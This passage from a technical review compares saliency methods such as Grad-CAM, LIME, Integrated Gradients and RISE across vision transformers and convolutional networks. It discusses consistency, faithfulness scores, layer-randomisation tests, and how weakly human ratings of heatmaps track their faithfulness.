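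| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |

The transformers lead with three of these four methods. With the fourth, Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt beat both transformers on all five collections, and the transformers average higher than the convolutional networks only because ResNet-50 scored very low. The researchers suggest that transformers do better because attention covers the whole image, whereas convolutions work locally. That can't be the whole reason, because ConvNeXt is made of convolutions and often scores closer to the transformers than to ResNet-50.

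Most of the transformers' lead comes from sensitivity. With the Grad-CAM family, the convolutional networks were slightly more consistent. The transformers may have been more sensitive because fine-tuning changed them more, so that the comparison with earlier stages of training found larger differences. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

A method can also have a high COSE when its heatmaps are useless. It could mark an irrelevant patch of wall, follow that patch through every flip and rotation, and move to an irrelevant patch of floor whenever the model's answer changed. The researchers describe the transformers' heatmaps as more coherent, but that is their judgement of example pictures.

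### Agreement and faithfulness

Human agreement and faithfulness don't reliably move together. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this directly by comparing their annotators' ratings with a score based on removing pixels, and found a rather weak correlation. Their score combines two changes in confidence. Let $\Delta_u$ be the change when the test alters the unmarked part of the image, and $\Delta_m$ the change when it alters the marked part. A faithful heatmap should have a small $\Delta_u$ and a large $\Delta_m$, so the score is the harmonic mean of

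$$e^{-\Delta_u} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - e^{-\Delta_m}.$$

With changes of 0.1 and 0.5, the two parts are 0.90 and 0.39 and the score is 0.55. A network that tolerates missing patches might give changes of only 0.05 and 0.2 for an equally good heatmap, and the score would fall to 0.30. The score therefore can't be used to compare a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B, even though the gaps were filled with the method from ROAD. Noise in the score also explains part of the weak correlation, because it weakens the score's correlation with any other measure.

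Another test alters the network instead of removing pixels, since a faithful heatmap has to change when the network is damaged. Cedro and Chlebus reset ten randomly chosen layers to random weights and measured how far the heatmaps departed from the originals, from 0 (no change in pattern) to 1 (no correlation left). For the pretrained ResNet-50 on the pets, Integrated Gradients scored 0.994 and Grad-CAM 0.904. Grad-CAM was best at marking the animals, at 0.458, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.358, not far above a random ranking. So the method people would trust most depended least on what the network had learned, though part of the gap in the reset test may come from Grad-CAM's coarse grid, since smooth maps tend to stay correlated.

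On the photographs of manufactured objects in Jia and colleagues' study, the ViT with rollout had the best overlap with the defects but the worst deletion score.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried choosing heatmaps for their appeal. For each image, they took the heatmap with the highest predicted rating from all the methods they had run on a ResNet-50. These heatmaps had an average Faithfulness Correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods together, so they were about as faithful as the rest on a metric that detects very little. Kazmierczak and colleagues then altered RISE so that the predicted rating helped set the weight of each random mask. A small contribution from the rating made some heatmaps tidier. When the rating alone set the weights, instead of the network's confidence, the heatmaps began to mark spurious areas and leave out relevant ones.
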